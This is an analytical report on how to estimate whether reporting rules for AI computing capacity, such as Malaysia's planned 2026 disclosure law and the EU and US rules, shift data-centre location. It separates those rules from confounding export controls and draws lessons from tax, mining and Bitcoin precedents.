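The same electricity reading could come from anywhere between 3,800 and 11,400 AI chips, or from ordinary servers and no AI chips at all. Power readings also miss chips that are switched off or still in boxes, although these count towards the site's potential training capacity.

The EU's database would not fill this gap even if every operator reported. The EU asks operators for the computing capacity of their servers, but the consultants found that this measure may have been too vague to capture servers with GPUs.

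Power records are more useful for testing a specific declaration. A site that claims to be running 20,000 B200s at full power cannot be drawing only 10 megawatts, since the chips alone would need 20. If a site declares 1,000 B200s and nothing else but draws 10 megawatts, about 7 megawatts are unexplained, even with a generous allowance for other equipment and cooling. Tom's Hardware concludes that authorities would need to inspect the equipment or track individual processors to find out how many chips there are.

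## Separating a disclosure rule from other policies

Malaysia's planned disclosure law will be hard to evaluate because the US government restricted the same chips within a week of the announcement. The restriction is a confounder, meaning something other than the disclosure rule that affects capacity and is associated with where or when the rule applies. Comparing places with and without a rule removes much of the effect of worldwide shocks, but not that of a confounder that mainly affects places with the rule.

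### A calendar of other policies

Researchers can find confounders by listing, with dates, everything else that may have changed where companies put AI chips. The table gives some of the main entries for the United States and Malaysia. The last column shows the likely direction of each entry's effect, which is judged, not measured.

| Date | Policy | Likely pull on capacity |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 and October 2023 | US limits on chip exports to China and some other countries | Away from China |
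| 13 January 2025 | US AI Diffusion Rule, which never took effect | Towards the US and favoured countries |
| June and August 2025 | Higher US tariffs on steel, aluminium and heavy equipment | Away from the US |
| July 2025 | Malaysian export permits for US-made AI chips; higher Malaysian electricity prices | Away from Malaysia |
| January 2026 | US review of some chip sales to China case by case | Towards China |
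| February 2026 | Malaysian limits on data centres unrelated to AI | Towards AI sites within Malaysia |
| July 2026 | Licence-free AI chips for approved buyers in the United Arab Emirates | Towards the UAE |
| 12 November 2026 | Announcement of Malaysia's disclosure law | Unknown |
| 19 November 2026 | US licences for AI chips going to Malaysia and four other countries | Away from those countries |

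The US government issued new chip controls shortly before the American reporting duty began and again shortly before it ended. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which also ran the survey of AI developers, appeared in the Federal Register on 25 October 2023, five days before President Biden's order. The government issued the AI Diffusion Rule a week before President Trump revoked that order.

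The AI Diffusion Rule would have required a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world, with easier access for a first tier of countries than for the other two tiers, according to Kirkland's *BIS Rescission of the Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Framework*. The Commerce Department dropped it on 13 May 2025, two days before it was due to apply. The rule could still have affected where companies chose to build, because for four months they had reason to expect it to take effect. It favoured building in the United States. Ending the American reporting duty would have done the same if the duty had discouraged building there, so either could explain a rise in the American share of sites chosen in early 2025.

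*Controls In The Cloud* (Holland & Knight, 2026) notes that BIS did not formally remove the rule from its regulations until November 2026. Using that removal to date the change would put it 18 months too late.

Tariffs can also distort a comparison between places. The US government doubled its steel and aluminium tariffs to 50% in June 2025 and extended them in August to 407 more product categories, including mobile cranes and bulldozers, according to BIS's *News and Updates*. The extension came 17 days after the EU's duty to notify began. If more expensive equipment slowed American construction, a comparison with the United States would make European construction look stronger than it was and could hide a loss caused by the EU rule.

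Policy changes in the comparison countries matter just as much. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made it easier for Chinese buyers to get some chips, and the July change did the same for the UAE. Comparing Malaysia with the UAE would therefore make the UAE's gain look like a loss for Malaysia.

The calendar of policies should also include government access to models before release, at least for studies of training runs. A developer that expects officials to examine its next model might train a smaller one or launch it later, but it would have little reason to move its chips.

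### Power, building limits and subsidies

Singapore's ban on new large data centres from 2019 to 2022 seems to have moved some data centres to Malaysia. Johor, the neighbouring Malaysian state, had almost no data-centre capacity in 2020 but about 397 megawatts in 2024, or 79% of Malaysia's total, according to AMRO's *Annual Consultation Report Malaysia 2026* (2026). AMRO, a regional economic research office, credits the ban with part of this growth. pv magazine's *Malaysia restricts non-AI data centers, citing energy concerns* (2026) also reports that the ban redirected the largest cloud companies to Malaysia.

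Neither source estimates how much of the growth the ban caused. Malaysia also had cheap power, plenty of land and generous tax breaks, and demand for computing was rising everywhere. In 2024 the Klang Valley, around Kuala Lumpur, had 37 data centres with a combined capacity of only 107 megawatts, while Johor had 12 data centres. National tax breaks applied in both areas, so they cannot easily explain why the large sites went to Johor. Johor's closeness to Singapore could explain it, but so could differences in land and local policy.

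Electricity costs data centres much more than reporting would. Malaysia's average electricity price is the lowest among the five Southeast Asian economies that AMRO compares, though a July 2025 price revision may raise data centres' bills by 10–14%. A site that draws 100 megawatts all year at 10 US cents per kilowatt-hour spends about $88 million, so the increase would add $9 million to $12 million a year. That is at least 130 times the $67,000 a year that the American reporting proposal would have cost each company.

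Tax breaks can be even larger. A new data-centre company in Malaysia can choose a special tax rate of 10% or 15%, or an allowance worth 60% or 100% of its capital spending. Building and equipping a site with 100 megawatts of IT power costs $3.8 billion, at $38 billion per gigawatt. If all that spending qualified, a 60% allowance would exempt about $2.3 billion of profit from tax, saving the company about $550 million at a 24% tax rate.

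These sums show that a small change in power prices or taxes could affect a site's costs many times more than the paperwork does, but not how many sites have moved because of such changes. To measure that, a researcher would need places that changed their power prices or tax breaks at different times, and could then make the same comparisons as for a disclosure rule.

Access to power sometimes limits where data centres can be built. By December 2024, data centres had applied for more than 11,000 megawatts, equal to about 40% of Peninsular Malaysia's generating capacity. Johor rejected around 30% of the data-centre applications it received between June and October 2024, mostly because operators had not shown that they would use resources sustainably. Counting only completed sites could make these rejections look like companies avoiding a new rule. Application records that include the dates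 and reasons for refusal would distinguish the two.

### Malaysia in November 2026

On 12 November 2026, Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, announced a law that would make data centres disclose their operators, locations, electricity use and imported GPUs. The law would be separate from a broader data-centre bill that the government expects to bring to Parliament in 2027, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs tilt Malaysia's data centres towards American giants*. Tom's Hardware reports that operators would also have to name their largest cloud customers.

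The US rule took effect on 19 November. One part requires a licence to ship advanced AI chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. Buyers with headquarters or an ultimate parent company in the United States are exempt, but the exporter must send BIS monthly reports on those shipments, as Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains.

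The other part applies to data centres anywhere in the world. Exporters need a licence if they know a site will give Chinese companies access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance. This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in the numbers it handles. An H100 has about 15,800 units, so the limit equals roughly 760 H100s. Data centres that already provide this much computing to Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence, according to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026).

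If construction in Malaysia falls in 2027, the disclosure law will be one of several possible causes. AMRO projected that capacity would grow from about 1 gigawatt at the end of 2025 to between 3 and 4 gigawatts by 2029, but a shortfall against that projection would not show which cause was responsible. The timing of the decline would not show this either, because the data are quarterly and both November announcements came in the same quarter.

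Comparing sites by chip type cannot separate the two policies either. The Jakarta Post's *Not all Malaysian data centers face new US chip curb, Minister says* (2026) reports Johari as saying that the disclosure law would apply only to GPUs under US export controls. A site with those GPUs may therefore be subject to both policies, and a site with other chips is subject to neither.

Several other things happened in the same weeks. On 24 November, the United States blacklisted Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company under investigation over suspected chip smuggling, and six related entities. One Malaysian bank paused new data-centre deals, and an executive there expected three to six months of uncertainty, according to The Straits Times' *Sudden chill amid a boom*. The operators DayOne and Firmus shelved plans to list their shares, and AirTrunk postponed raising $1.5 billion. The industry already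 faced questions about financing and returns before the US rule, according to The Star's *Potential US curb damper on DC boom* (2026).

Chinese customers had warning before November, so orders may have started to fall before either of the main announcements. Quartz (2026) reported that BIS reminded exporters at the end of May that chips for companies headquartered in China needed a licence even when the companies operated abroad, in countries such as Malaysia. BIS had also suspended for a year a rule that extended its blacklist to companies at least half owned by blacklisted ones. According to BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025), that suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026 unless BIS extended it.

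Malaysia also plans to charge operators for electricity that they reserve but do not use. Operators were using less than half of the power they declared in 2025, so many could save money by reserving less. Reserved power would then fall even if nobody cancelled a construction project. A study of the disclosure law should avoid using reserved power as an outcome measure, or at least compare it with construction visible in aerial or satellite images.

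A researcher could easily misidentify the cause of one cancelled lease. Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian affiliate, applied in July for land in the Port Klang Free Zone. The lease would have barred it from exporting chips without approval, and the company let the offer expire in early November, according to The Business Times. The cancellation happened before the disclosure plan, but both became public in the same month.

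People in the industry mostly blame the US rule for the losses they expect. A former project manager in Shanghai told The Straits Times that up to half of the future capacity already under contract in Southeast Asia might never appear. A Johor state official expected delays but no widespread cancellations. Samuel Tan, a property consultant, however, said that reporting duties would raise costs in Johor, along with audits and other compliance work. These forecasts come from people with money or policies at stake, so they are more useful for identifying possible causes than for measuring their effects.

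### Data that could separate the two policies

The exemption for American companies makes it possible to separate the effects of the policies. In Malaysia, the disclosure law would cover all operators, but only non-American ones would need a US licence for shipments to the country. Thailand is subject to the same licence requirement, so it could serve as a comparison if it does not adopt a similar disclosure law. The percentages below are invented and show the change in construction from earlier plans.

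| Operators | US licence | Malaysian disclosure | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| American, in Malaysia | No | Yes | −5% |
| Other, in Malaysia | Yes | Yes | −35% |
| American, in Thailand | No | No | 0% |
| Other, in Thailand | Yes | No | −30% |

The estimated effect of disclosure is −5 points whether we compare American operators in the two countries or the other operators. The licence accounts for −30 points in each country. Someone who looked only at non-American operators in Malaysia might have attributed the whole 35% fall to disclosure. The exporters' monthly reports are also a disclosure duty, but they apply to American operators in both countries, so any effect should cancel out.

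This comparison can still mislead if American operators gain business that rivals with Chinese links lose. Analysts at Kenanga Investment Bank expect demand in Malaysia to shift towards American customers and operators without Chinese links. If that shift added 10 percentage points to American construction in Malaysia and nothing in Thailand, the first row would show +5%, and the disclosure law would appear to attract data centres.

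The exemption also covers only the shipping licence. An American operator that rents more than the permitted amount of computing to a Chinese company still comes under the worldwide part of the rule. This could matter a great deal in Johor, where ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, leases about 90% of computing capacity, according to industry and government sources who spoke to The Straits Times. Some of ByteDance's computing may fall outside the rule, which exempts systems used only to recommend products or content. Researchers therefore need to know where each site's operator and main customers are headquartered, and what the customers use the chips for.

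Counting buildings and chips separately helps distinguish the effects of a disclosure rule from those of chip licensing. A refused licence can leave a finished building without chips, but a duty to report gives the owner little reason to leave it empty. Many finished but idle buildings would suggest that licensing is the cause. If companies stop beginning new construction, either policy could be responsible, and the dates of licence applications and refusals become more useful for telling which.

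Much of the information from before November is missing. "We do not even know who is importing these chips," Johari told Parliament on 1 December, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*. His ministry also lacked details of operators' Chinese customers. The disclosure law would produce such data only after companies had reacted to its announcement, and the exporters' monthly reports also start too late. Malaysia has asked the United States for a list of companies importing Nvidia's chips, which could supply part of the missing baseline if it includes past shipments.

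### Triple differences

Comparing two kinds of operator in two countries over time is an example of triple differences. The method suits any rule that covers some sites in a place but not others. It starts with a difference-in-differences comparison of covered sites, then subtracts the same comparison for uncovered ones.

Suppose a country makes owners report clusters above a certain size. The table shows how much capacity grows over the next two years. Outside the country, "covered" clusters are those large enough to need a report if the rule applied there.

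| Sites | Country with the rule | Elsewhere | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered | 40% | 60% | −20 points |
| Uncovered | 55% | 60% | −5 points |
| Difference | −15 points | 0 points | −15 points |

In the country with the rule, covered sites grew by 40%, which was 20 percentage points less than covered sites elsewhere. But uncovered sites in that country also grew 5 points more slowly than elsewhere, perhaps because electricity became more expensive. Subtracting those 5 points gives an estimated effect of −15 points. By that estimate, covered sites would have grown by 55% without the rule, so their capacity is 1.40 ÷ 1.55, or about 90%, of what it would have been.

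The method assumes that, without the rule, the difference in growth between covered and uncovered sites would have been the same in both places:

(covered growth − uncovered growth) in the country = (covered growth − uncovered growth) elsewhere.

This is weaker than assuming that covered sites would have grown equally fast in both places. Olden and Møen (2022) show that the estimate is still unbiased if the two ordinary comparisons are biased by the same amount. In the example, the other causes must have had the same 5-point effect on large sites as on small ones.

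The assumption fails if a confounder affects only covered sites. If an export licence cut the growth of large clusters by 10 points and did not affect small ones, the estimate would still be −15, but the reporting rule would account for only 5 of those points. Malaysia has this problem because the licence and the disclosure law apply to the same chips. Comparing its AI sites with ordinary data centres would remove the effect of electricity prices but not the effect of the licence.

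Ordinary data centres are also a doubtful comparison in Malaysia because the government has restricted them separately. Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim confirmed limits on new data centres unrelated to AI in February 2026, and pv magazine reported that they would last almost two years. If similar limits cut the growth of uncovered sites in the example from 55% to 45%, the gap between uncovered sites would widen to −15 points. The estimated effect of the disclosure rule would then shrink from −15 to −5 points, even though its actual effect had not changed.

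Companies may also react by splitting one large site into several small ones. If this added 3 points to the growth of uncovered sites, they would have grown 52% without the rule, not 55%. The true effect on covered sites would then be −12 points rather than the estimated −15, because the estimate counts the capacity that moved to uncovered sites as an extra loss.

Rules that begin on different dates, such as California's and New York's, need more care. *Better Understanding Triple Differences Estimators* (Ortiz-Villavicencio and Sant'Anna, 2025) shows that pooling all the places that have not yet adopted a rule can bias the estimate, because the share of covered sites and the trends may differ between those places. The paper recommends making a separate estimate with each comparison group and then combining the estimates. For China's emissions trading scheme, the standard regression found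 a significant effect on the share of low-carbon patents, while the paper's method found a smaller and statistically insignificant effect.

### Outcomes that the rule should not change

Researchers can also run a placebo test on an outcome that shares the rule's confounders but that the rule should not affect, as Kässi and Lehdonvirta did with cryptocurrency mines. For a rule on AI clusters, that outcome could be the construction of ordinary data centres or of other large electricity users, such as factories. If this construction also declines after the rule, power prices or financing are more likely causes than the rule itself.

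Data centres with Chinese-made chips may not be a suitable check for Malaysia. They don't need an American licence to buy Nvidia hardware, but Kirkland notes that BIS warned companies in May 2025 that using certain Huawei Ascend chips could itself break US rules. A fall in construction at those sites might therefore also come from export controls, and would not prove that the whole industry was in trouble.

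If the check outcome does not change, that is evidence against only the confounders that would affect both it and the main outcome. Checking factory construction, for example, can detect a shortage of electricity but not of AI chips. Several checks, each aimed at a particular entry in the calendar, are therefore more informative than one general check.

### Leaving out crowded periods

Some quarters have so many policy changes that researchers may prefer to leave them out. Leaving them out works when the other shocks are temporary. Suppose companies normally start 10 sites a quarter, a disclosure rule permanently reduces this by one, and lenders' caution removes another four for two quarters. The next six quarters would have 5, 5, 9, 9, 9 and 9 starts. Their average is 2.3 below normal, more than double the rule's true effect. Excluding the first two quarters gives the correct estimate of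 one fewer start per quarter.

Postponed projects can also distort the counts for later quarters. If the eight sites that lenders delayed all start during the following four quarters, starts rise to 11 a quarter and the rule appears to have encouraged construction. The excluded period would therefore have to cover both the pause and the recovery.

Excluding a quarter does not remove the effect of a policy that stays in force. If an export licence requirement permanently removed three starts a quarter, later quarters would still be four below normal, and researchers would still have to divide that loss between the licence requirement and the disclosure rule. For Malaysia, excluding the end of 2026 might remove the initial effect of the blacklisting, but the licence requirement would remain. Researchers should use the policy calendar to choose which dates to exclude before they see the results.

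### Bounds on how far trends may differ

Even a careful comparison may leave some confounding. Rambachan and Roth (2022), in *A More Credible Approach to Parallel Trends*, replace the assumption that the trends would have been exactly parallel with a limit on how far apart they could have moved. They split the estimated gap after a policy into two parts:

β = τ + δ

Here β is the estimated gap, τ is the policy's true effect, and δ is the gap that would have appeared anyway. Ordinary difference-in-differences sets δ to zero. One of the paper's alternatives is to limit its size, using the period before the policy as a guide:

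|δ| ≤ M × (largest departure from parallel trends before the policy)

The researcher chooses the multiplier M. If M is 1, the trends may diverge no more after the policy than they ever did before it. Suppose the estimate for the first year is −15 points and the largest departure in any earlier year was 5 points.

| M | Possible gap without the rule | Possible effect of the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −15 |
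| 1 | −5 to +5 | −20 to −10 |
| 2 | −10 to +10 | −25 to −5 |
| 3 | −15 to +15 | −30 to 0 |

The data support a harmful effect unless the other influences that year were at least three times as large as the worst earlier departure. A reader who thinks they were that large has good reason to reject the finding. Reporting the results for several values of M lets readers judge this for themselves.

The ranges in the table leave out sampling error. Including it widens them, especially when the earlier trends are uncertain, as *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022) points out. Those trends would be very uncertain with only two or three years of data on AI sites. The allowance for diverging trends also grows over time. If the trends can drift apart by 5 points each year, the possible error after two years is 10 points.

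Rambachan and Roth offer another limit for differences that change gradually. Suppose growth at covered sites was already falling behind by 4 points a year before the rule. If that yearly change could have sped up or slowed by at most 2 points, the gap without the rule would have been between −6 and −2 points. An estimate of −15 would then mean an effect between −13 and −9. This limit suits slow changes, such as a grid running out of spare power, better than sudden ones, such as a licence requirement that takes effect overnight.

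Using the largest earlier departure gives one unusual year a lot of influence. *Beyond Pretrends* (2026) extends the method to allow the average instead. If the departures in four earlier years were 1, 1, 1 and 5 points, the average is 2, and a multiplier of 1 gives an effect between −17 and −13 instead of between −20 and −10. Researchers should decide in advance which version to use, because they may be tempted to choose the one that gives the narrower range. For a single treated place, *Honest Inference for Synthetic Controls with Imperfect Fit* (2026) applies a similar limit to a steady difference in growth between that place and its synthetic comparison.

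All these limits assume that the past is a reasonable guide. Before November 2026, Malaysia had never faced an American licence requirement of this kind. If the licence reduced growth by 30 points and the largest earlier departure was 5, the multiplier M would have to be at least 6 to allow for the licence's effect. A study that used M = 1 would report too narrow a range and could attribute most of that effect to the disclosure law.

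### Why the EU's duties cannot be separated

The EU's AI rule has a confounder built into it, because the duty to notify the Commission and the safety duties have the same threshold and started on the same date. A regression with a separate term for each would contain

ρR + σS,

where R is 1 when the duty to notify applies, S is 1 when the safety duties apply, and ρ and σ are their effects. If R and S are always equal, the data can reveal only the sum ρ + σ.

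Suppose a study finds that the Act reduced the compute used to train covered models by 6%. The safety duties could account for all of the reduction and notification for none, or the other way round. Notification could even have raised compute by 2%, perhaps by reassuring customers, while the safety duties lowered it by about 8%. More data would make the 6% estimate more precise but wouldn't show which explanation is right. A triple-difference design wouldn't separate the two effects either, because models below the threshold are exempt from both notification and the safety duties.

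The study would support a claim about the whole package, which is useful to a government that plans to copy all of it. A government considering only a reporting duty could learn less. If it assumed that neither the reporting duty nor the package's other duties increase compute, it could conclude that reporting lowers compute by at most 6%. Under the same assumption, a precise finding that the package had no effect would mean that reporting had little or no effect.

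To directly estimate the effect of reporting, researchers need developers who face one set of duties without the other. A provider that notifies the Commission and then persuades it that the model does not belong in the systemic-risk class comes close, but such providers will probably be few and their models unusual. California's law separates the duties somewhat better, because developers with $500 million in revenue or less must report but do not need a safety framework. Comparing these developers with similar ones whose training runs fall just below 10^26 FLOP would give a better estimate of the effect of disclosure, if enough companies of that size could afford such large runs.

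## What reporting rules in other fields did to location

Economists have measured the effects of government rules that made banks, multinationals, oil companies and factories report information some of them would rather have kept private. None of these rules covers AI chips, but they have applied to enough people and companies, for long enough, to show how owners respond when they dislike a reporting duty.

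### Treaties with tax havens

Bank deposits are among the easiest things to move across a border, so they suggest what disclosure can do when moving costs almost nothing. In April 2009, the G20 group of large economies threatened tax havens with sanctions unless each signed at least 12 treaties promising to share bank information with other countries. The havens signed more than 300 by the end of the year. *The End of Bank Secrecy?* (Johannesen and Zucman, 2014) used confidential data from the Bank for International Settlements to track where the deposits went.

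Their data cover deposits from late 2003 to mid-2011 for 1,285 pairs of a saver's country and a haven, such as France and Switzerland. They compared pairs that had a treaty with pairs that did not, using difference-in-differences with a constant for each pair and each quarter. Deposits were an estimated 11% lower after a treaty, relative to pairs without one (−0.116 in logarithms, p = 0.035). The p-value implies a 95% interval for the reduction of roughly 1% to 20%.

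Hardly any of this money seems to have returned to its owners' home countries. Total deposits in the havens stayed at around $2.7 trillion from 2007 to 2011. When a country signed one more treaty, its residents' deposits rose by about 1.2% in each haven that had no treaty with it, and did not rise in havens that had one. Deposits grew by 60% in Cyprus, which signed only two treaties that met the international standard, and fell by 15% in Guernsey, which signed 19. French newspapers reported on a secret recording of a wealth manager advising one of the richest people in France to move $160 million from Switzerland to Hong Kong, Singapore or Uruguay, none of which had agreed to share information with France.

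Shifting also raised deposits in the comparison pairs, so the 11% may overstate the treaty havens' loss. Johannesen and Zucman model the shifting separately. They also ran a placebo test on deposits between banks, which are unrelated to personal tax evasion, and found no effect. The evidence on where deposits moved is weaker than the evidence that treaties had an effect. When they added separate controls for every country and every haven in each year, they still found a treaty effect but could no longer detect the shifting.

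Most depositors did nothing. If tax evaders owned about half of the deposits, as Johannesen and Zucman assume, they moved only about 22% of their money. They had little to fear, because a government could request information only about a named person it already had reason to suspect. The United States made 894 such requests from 2006 to 2010 under more than 80 treaties, although a single Swiss bank had admitted to having over 19,000 American clients with undeclared accounts.

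### Automatic reporting by banks

Under the Common Reporting Standard, which banks began to apply in 2016, tax authorities receive information about residents' foreign accounts without first having to suspect the owners. Banks in participating countries identify accounts that belong to foreigners, and tax authorities send the details to the owners' home countries every year. *Cross-Border Tax Evasion After the Common Reporting Standard* (Casi, Spengel and Stage, 2020) compares deposits that residents of EU and OECD countries held in six havens with those they held in 23 other places, from late 2014 to September 2017.

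After a haven passed its reporting law, deposits there fell by 11.9% relative to the comparison group, or about $46 billion across the six havens. The standard error was 5.4 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from roughly 1% to 22%. Casi and colleagues give 11.5% in the published version. The decline grew over the following year, which suggests that some owners waited to move their money until banks started collecting information.

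More than 100 countries have joined the standard, but the United States has not. Deposits in the United States rose by 10.9%, or about $60 billion, relative to those in other non-haven countries. The 95% interval just includes zero and is probably too narrow, because the United States was the only treated country. The same test showed no significant increase in Britain, Luxembourg, Hong Kong or Switzerland, all of which had joined. This fits the idea that savers were looking for a large financial centre outside the rule. But the data do not track individual deposits, and the American gain was larger than the six havens' loss, so some of it must have come from elsewhere.

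The rule had a larger effect where it provided more new information. The EU already had a scheme under which many banks reported or taxed the interest earned by residents of other member states. That scheme did not cover residents of OECD countries outside the EU, and their deposits in havens fell by 27.9% (standard error 8.4 points). Requiring reports on gigawatt data centres may have a weaker effect, as in the EU, because satellite images and building permits have usually revealed the sites already.

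*From Tax Secrecy to Tax Transparency?* (Parrinello 2026), a review for the EU Tax Observatory, reports that ten years on, the total amount of wealth held offshore has not fallen, but tax authorities can see more of it. In Denmark, the first country to give researchers the necessary data, the standard may have closed about 70% of the gap in tax on offshore wealth. Much of the money stayed where it was and became visible, which is usually the purpose of a disclosure rule.

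Other owners changed what they held or how it was classified. About 9% of the money that left tax havens between 2013 and 2016, or some $45 billion, went into British property, which the standard does not cover. A company also does not have to name its true owners if it counts as an active business, and the account holder makes the initial declaration that it does. The bank is supposed to check this declaration but may avoid doing so to keep the client. In leaked records from an Isle of Man bank, the bank itself did not have to report 81% of the wealth of residents of participating countries, because the rules let it leave the reporting to smaller firms. Clients controlled some of those firms, so they were in effect reporting on themselves.

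The effect also depended heavily on enforcement. Parrinello cites research finding that strong enforcement in havens increased the return of money by up to 73%, while weak enforcement produced no response. A study that finds no movement after an AI rule would therefore need to establish whether companies stayed because they accepted the rule or because nobody was enforcing it.

### Country-by-country tax reports

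Buildings and machines are more like AI clusters than bank deposits are, and a European tax rule provides some evidence about them. Since 2016, multinationals with a presence in the EU and more than €750 million in revenue have had to report confidentially to tax authorities their profit, tax, staff and physical property in each country. In *Real Effects of Private Country-by-Country Disclosure*, De Simone and Olbert (2021) compared subsidiaries of companies above the threshold with those of smaller companies, using 687,406 annual records from 2012 to 2018.

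The largest response was in six countries with favourable tax systems: Cyprus, Ireland, Luxembourg, Malta, the Netherlands and Switzerland. Investment in physical assets there rose by 1.9 to 2.2 percentage points of total assets relative to the comparison group, depending on the controls. For the average subsidiary, that meant roughly €14 million to €16 million more in buildings and equipment. The 95% intervals run from about 0.9 to 3.4 points. In the rest of Europe, the increase was about 0.2 points.

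Companies had often recorded profits in low-tax countries where they had few workers or machines. The new reports made this mismatch easy to see, and the most likely explanation is that companies responded by putting real operations where they already declared profits. An AI company that owned a cluster through a foreign subsidiary might similarly put some chips in the subsidiary's country, so that the arrangement looked less like an attempt to avoid reporting.

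The investment probably came from other countries, but the evidence for that is indirect. De Simone and Olbert used regression discontinuity, which compares companies just above the threshold with those just below it, and found no clear change in companies' total physical investment. One estimate was a rise of 0.4 points, with an interval from about −0.8 to 1.6, so a modest change in the total remains possible. The same method gave weaker evidence for the increase in the six countries, with estimates of 1.4 and 1.6 points that were significant only at the 10% level. It also showed a fall of about one point outside those countries, but this was no longer significant with controls.

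Companies just above the threshold also closed an estimated 18% to 30% of their subsidiaries in tax havens, perhaps because they wanted to look less aggressive or no longer needed the subsidiaries. De Simone and Olbert also cite evidence that some privately owned firms reported less revenue to stay under €750 million. Companies might similarly bunch below a compute threshold.

The most useful result for AI is that making it expensive for companies to leave seems to have removed most or all of the response. Several European countries charge an exit tax on assets that a company moves abroad. Among multinationals with less of their property in countries with an exit tax, investment in the six favourable countries rose by 3.0 points. Among those with more, the estimated change was −0.4 points, with an interval from about −1.8 to 1.0.

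The rule did make companies pay somewhat more tax. Joshi (2020), in *Does Private Country‐by‐Country Reporting Deter Tax Avoidance and Income Shifting?*, used the same threshold and found that their effective tax rates rose by one to two percentage points. According to *Anticipatory effects of corporate tax shaming* (2026), some 6,000 multinationals in Europe will have to publish their country-by-country tax data by the end of 2026, so researchers will soon be able to test whether public reporting adds to the effect of confidential reporting.

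### Oil, mining and greenhouse gases

Companies cannot move oil wells and mines abroad, but they can decide not to open new ones. *The Effect of Mandatory Extraction Payment Disclosures* (Rauter 2020) studied rules that required European and Canadian oil, gas and mining companies to publish their payments to foreign governments. The rules took effect at different times, and the study compared covered companies with competitors that did not have to disclose.

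The disclosing companies paid host governments more, invested less and obtained fewer extraction licences than those competitors. De Simone and Olbert put the fall in investment at 7.1% of total assets. The effects were stronger for companies at high risk of public shaming, so publicity seems to explain part of them.

Lower investment by these companies does not necessarily mean fewer mines. If a competitor takes up a licence that a disclosing company passes over, the mine opens in the same place under another owner, and the comparison exaggerates the loss. The same could happen with a good data-centre site, since a company the AI rule did not cover would still want the land and grid connection. Counting chips by owner would then show a loss even though the number at the site had not changed.

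Greenhouse-gas reporting is the best of these cases for testing whether measurement alone changes behaviour. The US Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program requires thousands of industrial facilities to measure and report their emissions. Tomar (2023), in *Greenhouse Gas Disclosure and Emissions Benchmarking*, found that facilities cut emissions by 7.9% after the figures became public. Measurement without disclosure seemed to have no effect. Disclosure let companies compare their emissions with their rivals', and worries about future legislation appear to have motivated the cuts.

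The 7.9% reduction in emissions does not necessarily mean that production capacity fell. A factory can emit less by burning cleaner fuel or wasting less heat, and the figure does not show how much of the reduction came from making fewer goods or making them elsewhere. Similarly, an AI developer could report less compute by training a smaller model on the same cluster. Benchmarking gives a factory with cleaner rivals a reason to cut its emissions, but it could increase capacity in AI, because a developer that sees rivals with more chips has a reason to buy some.

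### Bitcoin mining after China's ban

Bitcoin miners have moved their computers. They use specialised machines to compete to add entries to the currency's shared ledger, and they earn new coins when they succeed. A mine needs cheap electricity and an internet connection, but little else limits where it can be.

In May 2021, China's government called for a crackdown on Bitcoin mining, and provinces began closing mining operations within weeks. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, a university research group, estimates each country's share of the computing power used for mining.

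| Date | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| September 2019 | about 75% | about 4% |
| April 2021 | 46% | 17% |
| August 2021 | 0% | 35% |
| January 2022 | 21% | 38% |

The world's total mining power fell by about half between May and early July 2021 and recovered by around the end of the year. Evidently, many owners shipped their machines abroad and restarted them within months, or other miners replaced them. But China's share had already dropped by almost 30 percentage points before the crackdown, so comparing 2019 with 2022 would overstate the crackdown's effect.

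China's estimated share of Bitcoin mining was zero in July and August 2021 and 22% in September. The zero is not believable, because nobody could have reinstalled that many machines in a month. The Cambridge researchers thought it likely that many miners had kept operating secretly, using foreign internet relays to hide their location, and had become less careful over time. The ban therefore led some miners to move and others to hide, and for two months the hidden machines appeared in the data to have left China.

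The later figures are uncertain too. The Cambridge estimates come from a few mining pools (groups of miners who share their earnings) that together had only around a third of the world's mining power. The pools located their members by internet address, and the researchers warned that this probably inflated the shares of Germany and Ireland. They knew of little large-scale mining there and suspected that miners elsewhere were routing their traffic through those countries.

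China's share of the world's mining power fell from 46% in April 2021 to 21% in January 2022. If the world total was about the same in both months, China lost a little over half of its mining power. A disclosure rule is very unlikely to drive out that large a share of AI capacity, because it is far weaker than a ban. A miner who stayed in China despite the ban risked losing the whole business, while one who complied with a reporting rule would lose only some privacy. AI clusters are also harder to move, because training chips need fast links to each other and usually elaborate cooling, while mining machines work independently and can run in a shed or a shipping container.

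Electricity supply limited where the miners could go. Kazakhstan's share of mining rose from about 8% in April 2021 to 18% in August, but the country ran short of electricity, and its grid operator cut off miners in January 2022.

### The American survey of miners

The United States tried a pure disclosure rule for Bitcoin mining in 2024. The Energy Information Administration, the federal agency that collects energy statistics, estimated that mining used between 0.6% and 2.3% of the country's electricity and wanted better figures. In January it obtained emergency approval for a compulsory survey of the electricity used by 82 mining companies.

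The Texas Blockchain Council, a trade group, and Riot Platforms, a mining company, sued in February. They argued that no emergency justified skipping the usual public comment period. A federal judge in Texas temporarily blocked the survey, and on 1 March the agency agreed to abandon it and destroy any answers received. The agency could still propose a survey through the ordinary procedure.

The survey ended too soon to show whether miners would have moved. The case does show that companies can fight a reporting duty in court, which must have cost these plaintiffs far less than shipping their machines abroad. AI companies have the same option. A government that checked only whether companies moved, built smaller clusters or hid them would miss lawsuits, which can end the rule altogether.

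### Which differences matter for AI

Before applying a result from these fields to AI, a researcher has to check whether the conditions that produced it also exist in AI. The entries in this table are judgements based on the studies.

| Rule | Cost of moving | Cost of being seen | Who decides | Room outside the rule | Main response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank reporting | Almost none | Back taxes and fines | Very many savers | Ample | Most money stayed; some moved or changed form |
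| Country-by-country tax reports | Moderate | Closer tax audits | Thousands of multinationals | None in the EU for large firms | Some investment moved |
| Extraction payments | Impossible for an existing mine | Public shaming | Oil, gas and mining companies | Competitors without the duty | Covered companies invested less |
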